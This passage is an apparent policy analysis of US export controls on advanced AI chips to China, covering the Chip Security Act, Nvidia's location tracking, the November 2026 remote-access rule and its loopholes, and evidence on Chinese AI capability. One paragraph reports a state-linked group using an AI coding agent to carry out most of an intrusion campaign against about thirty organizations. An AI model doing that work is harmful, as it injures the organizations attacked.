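BIS had a budget of about $191 million and roughly 600 employees in 2024, while the United States exports around $2 trillion in goods a year. Most of those exports need no license, but BIS has to find the ones that do. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which is less than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough, partly because BIS's technology is outdated.

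They therefore favor checks by private companies, including auditors whom BIS would accredit, although no such accreditation exists yet. Private checks would save the government money, but an exporter profits from the sale it is supposed to question, and an auditor might depend on the exporter for business. BIS would still need enough staff to repeat some of the checks itself.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

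Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are and to tell the government if they suspect that some have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). On 3 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final package when Eastland reported this the next day in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

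The bill may require less than its supporters suggest. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as acceptable methods. If the Commerce Department accepted attestations alone, a dishonest buyer could meet the requirement with a false statement like those the defendants in the criminal cases allegedly made.

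The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, uses data from servers and communication delays to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

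Nvidia has also argued that diversion is too small to matter, and in October 2026 it called the known cases insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. Known cases are a poor basis for that conclusion, since the purpose of tracking is to find the unknown ones. Ten thousand chips may also be decisive for one laboratory even if they add little to a large country's total.

The company's remaining objection, made in 2025, was that hidden controls or remote off switches would give hackers a way into every chip. Infobae explains that the bill requires neither, because it would let the government find a diverted chip but not disable it. Any added connection gives attackers another possible way in, so Avellar and Grunewald want the location software to have only limited contact with the rest of the chip. The objection would apply much more strongly to a stricter bill that Foster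 plans, which would make each advanced processor verify a license before connecting.

On 30 November, after Huang's return, Nvidia changed course and announced that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold, and Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. The software runs on the customer's own servers, so someone who has smuggled a server can leave it out of the monitoring. Fleet Intelligence is probably most useful to honest operators, who can use it to prove where their chips are, and to inspectors, who can first check the operators who can't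 provide that proof.

### The four tests for restricted buyers

In all the schemes to get chips to China without a license that the Justice Department describes in detail, someone allegedly concealed the buyer or the destination. Two defendants have admitted taking part in such schemes. Zheng allegedly told a partner who had drafted a message to possible recruits, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Criminal cases somewhat overstate how common concealment is, because they don't include people who buy openly and legally.

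States also try to stop these purchases through license requirements, seizures and arrests, though often after the chips have gone. Whether a seller suspects a buyer depends on what the seller can see. A single Chinese contact on an email thread helped stop a $170 million order, while an order of similar size from a Houston company went through. Sellers refuse orders when they know who the customer is, but the indictment in the Super Micro case accuses a manufacturer's own co-founder of deceiving its compliance staff, and a reseller may have strong reasons not to ask who the customer is.

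So "unadversarial" is the wrong word for these buyers, although many of them seem to have obtained chips anyway. It is still accurate for an American company ordering the same chips for a building in Virginia, and for Chinese purchases of chips below the control limits. According to Eastland, Nvidia's weaker chips brought in $2.4 billion in China between August and October 2026. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could apparently also rent the restricted chips in another country without hiding anything.

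## Renting chips abroad: from controlling shipments to controlling access

In January 2009, BIS advised that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting, because it did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. BIS repeated the advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took the same view of a program running on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it.

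After 2022, this advice left a large gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. It would log in over the internet, copy its data to the rented machines, train its model and download it. Because the chips stayed in Malaysia, the company did not need to smuggle them or use false papers.

CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains the headquarters test for Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The test did not close the gap for rentals, because the chips went to the owner of the data center, which could be a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent.

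### The growth of data centers in Southeast Asia

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, far above where their economies rank, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021.

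These figures include data centers that do ordinary work, so they don't show how much computing power Chinese companies rented. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* says that Chinese demand for remote access helped drive the boom, but doesn't say how much of the boom it accounts for. Outsiders also seem to know little about who uses Malaysia's data centers. By June 2026, data centers there had signed contracts for 8.4 gigawatts of power. Analysts linked about 30 percent of this to American companies and called the other users "less clear", according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*.

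Nvidia tried to limit the practice shortly before the government did. In early November 2026 it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 20,000 chips could still have rented 9,800 of them to Chinese customers under that limit.

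### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on remote access on Sunday 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect when it was published four days later. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that government departments had disagreed about issuing the rule.

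The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data center if the sender has "knowledge" that the data center will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS will review applications case by case.

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Chinese founders move a parent company from Shenzhen to Singapore, its status is harder to judge, because the rule also directs sellers to ask about ownership and control by people in China.

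BIS adds up the computing power that all restricted companies receive at one data center, so ten Chinese start-ups that rent 100 H100s each can take an operator over the threshold. It also combines the totals for "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings.

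The control still applies after delivery. Suppose a Japanese operator imports 2,000 H100s for local banks, and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company from Shanghai. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a license even though no chip has moved. This requirement applies to whoever holds the hardware, even if someone else imported it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers that ship without a license must warn the recipient about the requirement.

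The controls also cover chips inside foreign-made servers. American export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies can't rely on that exemption for these servers.

Operators that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Some press reports mistook this deadline for the date when the whole rule takes effect.

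The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows each user. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, it may not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement. The exception lets Chinese retailers and social media companies keep renting chips abroad for an important part of their business. But compliance is hard to prove, because the same chips can train a language model and an operator may not be able to see which program a customer is running.

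### New licenses for five countries

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips' use, because Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finds a higher than normal risk of diversion there. The exemption for companies with headquarters in the United States depends on monthly reports from their suppliers. (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as well, with an exception for approved companies, although BIS's own summary names only the five.)

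The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. A Singapore research institute that wants its own chips must now wait for a license, while one that rents from an American provider is less affected. But American operators are not exempt from the data center control, so one that rents chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a license like any other operator.

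Analysts expected the rule to cause delays. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA that the bigger short-term problem was uncertainty, because lenders will not finance a project without knowing when its chips will arrive. Foo Zhiwei of Macquarie Capital expected "a slowdown, not a halt". Both forecasts date from the rule's first days, before anyone had seen how BIS would handle applications.

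Singapore's government said it does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Malaysia's trade minister had said a week earlier that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Both governments have reason to cooperate, because BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

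BIS also tightened the January 2025 license requirement for chip factories and packaging companies, which leaves designers in some countries with fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad. Holland & Knight points out that unapproved Israeli designers will be affected immediately.

The rule may still change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. China could also press for changes. According to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, the United States had agreed under a trade truce to hold off on new technology restrictions in return for critical minerals, and Beijing warned of countermeasures after the rule appeared.

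### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 12 million TPP is about 750 of them. It is only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The threshold therefore permits

750 × 1.2 × 10^22 ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP per year.

The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example needed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese company could train it on rented chips in about eight months without the provider needing a license under the new data center control. The 5,000 H100s that could train it in about five weeks have a combined TPP of 79 million, far above the control's threshold. The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but doesn't cap the total amount of computation. The delay would seriously hurt a company competing with the leading laboratories, but a company that could wait could still train a useful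 model.

Running a finished model takes much less compute. Each token requires about two operations per weight, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for this model. At the same utilization, which is optimistic for this kind of work, 750 H100s could produce about two million tokens per second, enough to serve 100,000 people at once at 20 tokens per second each.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. It is less than half the January 2025 rule's allowance for small shipments, which Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* says covers amounts that do not present significant national security risks. But that allowance was not meant for Chinese companies, so it is a poor guide to how much computing power BIS should let them rent.

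A second limit matters for small sites. BIS says a 2023 rule already requires a license for chips going to a data center if one restricted company will use more than half of the center's computing power. The next table applies both limits to a Chinese company that rents H100s abroad, assuming the sites have no other restricted customers.

| H100s rented | Over 12 million TPP | Over half of a site |
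|---|---|---|
| 500 of 5,000 at one site | no | no |
| 1,000 of 5,000 at one site | yes | no |
| 600 of 1,000 at one site | no | yes |
| 700 of 5,000 at each of ten linked sites | yes | no |
| 700 of 5,000 at each of ten unlinked sites | no | no |

The last row shows the largest gap. The company rents 7,000 H100s, but no operator has passed either limit because BIS set the threshold for data centers and their links rather than for the customer's total. Each operator sees only one modest customer. Somebody would have to compare the customer lists of all ten operators to find the pattern, and the rule does not seem to make anyone responsible for that.

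Seven thousand chips scattered across distant sites are less useful than 7,000 in one building, because slow connections between the sites would delay a training run. The company could more easily train ten separate models or test ten versions of an idea. Scattering the chips would hardly affect running finished models, since each site can answer its own users. Training methods that exchange results between sites less often would make joint training more practical, but the sites might then count as linked, since the definition includes digital connections. It isn't clear how BIS would treat a customer that connected the sites without the operators' help.

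Another gap is that Chinese companies can still lease data centers in the United States, as analysts noted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The rule applies only to chips that go abroad. American officials could investigate such a lease more easily than one in Malaysia, though, since the operator and its records would be within their jurisdiction.

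### Whether BIS can regulate a rental

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and transfers of items within a foreign country. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to go further, because it regulates a service that one foreign company provides to another.

BIS had supported a change in the law. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would expand the 2018 act to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of cloud computing to access technologies, including AI chips. The bill has received some bipartisan support but has not become law. An operator challenging the rule could argue that BIS would not have wanted a new power if it already had one. BIS could answer that it only wanted to remove doubt about its existing power.

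Its case is strongest for new shipments. When a supplier sends a server to Malaysia, that is an ordinary export, and American rules have long made licenses depend on how the buyer will use the goods, as they did for computers in the 1990s.

For chips already in place abroad, BIS relies on the argument that a change of use is a transfer. Its general regulations give this some support, since they define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user. But a court might doubt that an operator has transferred anything when it rents a chip to a bank one week and a Chinese laboratory the next, because it has kept the chip and sold computing both times.

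The 90-day requirement looks weakest. An operator that has served Chinese companies since 2024 has not changed how its chips are used, and WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the new license would lift. This may explain why BIS threatened these operators with future export restrictions, since it can refuse them new chips without proving that the old rentals were illegal.

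### Whether the rentals were already illegal

BIS also claims that some of these rentals had violated its rules since 2023. A rule from that year required a license for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or another restricted country. In a passage that Holland & Knight quote, BIS now says this control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments received by such companies. BIS reads the phrase to also cover chips that a restricted company bought through someone else, and chips in a data center where it remotely used more than half the computing power. It advises violators to report themselves.

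The National Law Review's "Toaster" article overstates BIS's position when it says BIS now holds that renting computing power to China was always a violation. Even on BIS's reading, a data center with many customers would have been lawful if no restricted company had more than half of the capacity or was behind the purchase of the chips. BIS's position is also compatible with the 2009 advice, because that advice concerned the rental, while the 2023 requirement concerned the shipment of chips to the building. BIS can hold both that the rental was not an export and that the supplier exported the chips for the renter.

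But the 2023 rule did not expressly say that it covered chips for rent, and lawyers had good reason to think it did not. Wiley's note says that, before November 2026, American export controls did not bar data centers from providing this access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". A company facing a fine for a rental in 2024 could argue that it had no fair warning, especially about the 50 percent line, which seems to have been new in 2026. BIS's reading of the phrase is possible, but its three years of silence count against punishing people who read it differently.

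The forum claim depends less on the law than on how the rentals worked in practice. Operators accepted Chinese customers as ordinary business, so access was not adversarial by the four tests, even if BIS is right about the law. Since 19 November, a Chinese company that wants to rent several thousand H100s in one foreign data center needs the operator to obtain a license, or must hide who owns the company. A Chinese company that wants a few hundred can still ask openly, but should expect questions about its owners.

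### From chips to models

The November rule also covers some uses of rented chips. A data center operator may need a license when its customer is not a restricted company but trains models for one or provides models to one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation. For example, if a Singapore developer rents 1,000 H100s and supplies the resulting model to a company in Shanghai, the operator may need a license. The operator can look up who owns the developer, but learning who the developer's customers are will be much harder.

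The same rule removed a more direct control on models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up the country tiers, had also restricted exports of the weights of certain closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The 750 H100s that a restricted company can now rent at one site would need about eleven years to perform that many operations.

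The 2025 rule would have required developers to get permission to send model weights to most countries, because anyone who obtains the weights can use the model without the chips that trained it. This requirement never operated in practice because of an order not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) dates that order to 13 May 2025. The November 2026 rule deleted the requirement.

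As a result, a data center in Malaysia may need a license to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, but no control specific to model weights stops an American developer from sending that company a model trained with ten times as much computing as those chips perform in a year. Other export rules could still apply, for example if the developer knew that the model would help a weapons program. Developers also have little reason to hand over weights they have chosen not to publish. Theft was always the greater danger, and a license requirement does little to prevent it.

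Developers usually sell access to a closed model over the internet and run it on servers they own or rent. In 2026, a US government letter reportedly required a license for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Such a requirement is hard to reconcile with BIS's older position that foreign users of hosted software received no export if they could not download the program. A license requirement for model access is easier to enforce than a limit on rented chips because the developer handles every request and can cut off a customer immediately.

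## What the controls have done to AI in China

American officials expect the controls to work in a series of steps. With fewer and slower chips, Chinese developers can do less training and inference. Their AI should then be weaker, or too scarce to meet demand, and China should gain less military and economic advantage from it. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. For example, a company short of chips may still build an excellent model, and an army may get all it needs from a year-old model. The evidence about chips is fairly good, but it gets weaker with each later step.

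### China's stock of chips

The most detailed public counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, uses an Epoch AI count that puts China's share at 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 5.5 percent. According to Epoch AI, the count covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei acquired between 2022 and 2025. The figures rest on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, they track who owns a chip rather than who uses it, so H100s that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are not counted as China's. Another 3.36 million chips belong to smaller companies or unknown owners, and some of those may be in China too.

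Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher figure, which relies on customs records. Since 2022, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States. Smuggling may explain much of the difference between the two counts, since smuggled chips go undisclosed. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. If the lower count excludes these chips and is also measured in H100 equivalents, adding them brings China's total to about 1.8 million, or 8.5 percent of the world's stock.

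The controls explain only part of this gap. Before they tightened, Nvidia had about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market, but China supplied only 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Without the controls, China would probably have a larger share of the world's chips, but American companies would still own far more because they spend far more.

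### Two governments hold back the H200

American policy has allowed H200 sales to China case by case since January 2026, but too few chips have arrived to narrow the gap much. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million by the end of that month, and Beijing had approved purchases of about 400,000, according to Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026). By mid-May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. One source told Reuters that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Two months later, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible.

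Beijing did not want its companies to depend on American technology. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favor Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing approved each purchase separately and that most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

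By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $25,000 per chip, the stockpile would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. That is about 100,000 chips at the same price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the sources' number is too high. If the sources are right, the number of chips waiting for permission from Beijing, rather than Washington, was equal to more than half of the 1.12 million in Epoch's count.

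On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Chinese companies have also bought weaker chips in bulk. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If each card had a TPP of 2,400, the level at which controls on data-center chips begin, three million of them would have about as much processing power as 450,000 H100s. They would be much less useful for large training runs, because such cards have slower links and memory. But an order of that size could supply a lot of inference, and limits on individual chips don't prevent such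 orders.

### How far behind the permitted chips are

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured how much slower the permitted chips are. They collected the specifications of 102 data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia adapted for AI) that Nvidia released from the mid-2000s to 2025, and calculated each one's processing performance and density. They applied the American rules of 2022 and 2025 to find the best chip that Nvidia could export in each year, and compared it with the best available in the United States.

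| Rules | Best exportable chip | How many times faster the B300 is, by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H800 | 3.54 |
| 2025, before the H200 decision | H20 | 23.6 |
| After the H200 decision | H200 | 3.54 |

The first and last figures match because the H800 and the H200 have the same TPP. All three figures are based on the B300's speed in 4-bit arithmetic, which gives it a TPP of about 56,000. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly for inference. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, a B300 is only two to three times as fast as an H200.

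A buyer can partly make up for slower chips by purchasing more of them, so Del Sozzo and colleagues also compared processing performance per dollar. The B300 delivered 5.16 times as much processing per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. A Chinese company that could freely buy H200s would therefore pay about two and a half times as much as an American one for the same processing, not counting the extra electricity. That is a serious handicap, but a government could cover the added cost with subsidies.

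A fixed limit also becomes stricter over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years. After three years at that rate, a buyer confined to the same chip is behind by a further factor of

2^(3 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 4.3.

In the 1990s, officials kept raising export limits because ordinary products kept reaching them. With AI chips, a fixed limit puts China further behind over time, as long as no other supplier catches up with Nvidia.

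These comparisons use peak speeds and leave out memory. They also assume that the controls work and that no company outside the controls sells a comparable chip. They therefore measure how strict the rules are. A Chinese laboratory with smuggled or rented Blackwell chips would not face the same gap.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is closer to Nvidia in the performance of individual chips than in output. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than the Ascend 910C, which they call the best Chinese AI chip. The newer Ascend 950PR performs up to 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and has 128 gigabytes of Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. That gives it a TPP, the measure used in American export rules, of about 8,000, half that of an H200 and a seventh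 of a B300's. Huawei plans an improved version, the 950DT, for the end of 2026 and new models in late 2027 and late 2028.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Huawei has supplemented the Chinese supply with stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

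The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* separately reaches much the same result. It assumes Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's output grows faster. The paper argues for keeping the controls, but its generous assumptions about Huawei work against that argument, which makes the result more convincing.

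Manufacturing is the other obstacle for Huawei, which no longer has access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC works without extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and that its costs are high and many of its chips are defective. Huawei's customers also have to use its software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes Chinese chip software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

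Much of Huawei's difficulty comes from American and allied controls on memory and chipmaking machines. Selling China more H200s would not relax those controls, and banning the H200 again would not by itself make Huawei's factories less productive.

### How far behind the models are

Chinese models trail by much less than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

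When models improve this fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. One task was to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. In another test, on 41 recent flaws in a widely used browser component, the most capable closed models gained full control about twenty times and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference.

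None of these results isolates the effect of the controls. Epoch's four-month figure comes from comparing open models with closed ones, and American companies may also release open models weaker than their best. Chinese developers can learn from American research, and they differ from their American rivals in funding and staff as well as chips. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls.

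There is also good evidence that some of these models depended on restricted chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, examined the weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Training starts from random weights whose exact values depend on how many cores and threads the chip uses to generate them, and traces of those values survive in the finished model. The researchers tried different hardware configurations until one reproduced the traces. Six models released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older generation. The researchers confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for two of the six, including Kimi K3.

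Strictly, this identifies the hardware that generated the starting weights, though it would be odd to switch to slower chips for training. It doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, and The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers acknowledging this. The companies could have rented the chips abroad. But if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips, the model's lag behind American models probably understates how far behind a Chinese developer would be with permitted chips alone.

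### What Chinese developers say about shortages

James describes an unconfirmed leaked transcript in which DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and received 16,000. If the transcript is genuine, China's best-known AI developer got 8 percent of the chips it requested from the domestic supplier that Beijing wants companies to use. Huawei's total production for the year was about 750,000 chips, well below the two million that the Council on Foreign Relations assumed for 2026.

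Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said publicly that the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. A company that wants permission to import or rent more chips has a reason to complain of a shortage, so such statements deserve less weight than what the companies pay.

### Scarcity, self-sufficiency and efficiency

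Restricted chips cost far more in China than elsewhere, as they should if the controls limit Chinese developers. At the end of October an eight-chip H200 server sold on the mainland for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. That is over $110,000 per chip, more than four times the average price that the Houston smuggler agreed to pay Lenovo, although the server price also covers other parts. The American controls are only one cause of the high price. It had tripled within a year, and Washington had begun to license the H200 during that year, so rising demand and Beijing's import limits probably account for much of the increase. Servers with Blackwell chips, which cost more than 20 million yuan each, are better evidence of the controls' effect because Washington never approved those chips for China.

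The Institute for Progress, a policy group that opposed selling more advanced chips to China, modeled how much would change without the controls. It estimated that with no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, though Epoch thinks smuggling has supplied about a third of China's computing power. If Washington approved the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China, the ratio would fall below four to one. In the most extreme scenario, China would come out slightly ahead if every American company sold similar chips there. That scenario assumes that a huge amount of supply would be diverted to Chinese buyers and that Beijing would allow it, which the events of 2026 make doubtful.

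Critics such as Jensen Huang argue that the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. If so, Chinese output should grow, and eventually grow faster than Nvidia's, but Huawei's output is shrinking relative to Nvidia's. Sales in China have moved to Chinese suppliers. Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei's share of the Chinese market should reach 60 percent in 2026, and that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86 percent of a $67 billion market by 2030. But Huawei gained market share while the American and Chinese governments were both keeping out Nvidia, its main competitor.

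Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the critics to be right in the long run. They point out that Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery did not stop the United States and continental Europe from building their own industries. Chinese memory makers already produce an older type of high-bandwidth memory and are catching up quickly, and Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease as production grows through 2030. Supporters of the controls could accept all this and still argue that a delay of several years is worthwhile, as supporters of the old supercomputer controls argued about India. China already wanted a self-sufficient chip industry before 2022, and which side is right depends on how much it would have invested in one if companies like Tencent could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

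Finally, Chinese engineers might make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods. DeepSeek reportedly used only a few thousand H800s for the models that made it famous, and it worked around the slow links between them. This was an achievement, but the H800 was a powerful chip that Chinese companies could at first buy legally. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can apply them to many more chips. Efficiency reduces the computing power that everyone needs to reach a given level of ability. This helps a follower stay within a few months of the leaders but doesn't remove the advantage of having more hardware. If DeepSeek could do without more hardware, it would have had little reason to seek 200,000 Huawei chips or to use Blackwell chips.

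The prices and Huawei's low output fit the view that Chinese developers are short of computing power, and the American controls are a major cause. The controls seem to have delayed China's best models by months at most, partly because those developers have kept getting American chips.

### Economic and military effects

A chip shortage should make it harder to sell AI widely than to build one good model, because every additional customer needs more inference. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But low prices or giving models away could also explain the gap, and Epoch's comparison doesn't separate these causes.

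There is even less evidence about the armed forces, the original concern. Nobody seems to have publicly measured whether the Chinese military has less AI, or worse AI, because of the controls. In one well-documented espionage case, Anthropic detected a group in September 2025 that was using its coding agent to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Limits on China's chips made no difference because the group was using an American model over the internet.

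A military unit could also run a Chinese open model on its own machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes,

which just fits in the memory of eleven Ascend 950PR chips. A few more would provide working memory. Huawei makes hundreds of thousands of chips a year, and an army would presumably be near the front of the queue. The controls may have delayed the training of such a model, but once its weights are public, they can hardly keep a unit from running a few copies. The shortage would matter much more for a task like analyzing surveillance video from a whole country, which could keep many thousands of chips busy all day.

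## How getting AI chips differs from getting fissile material

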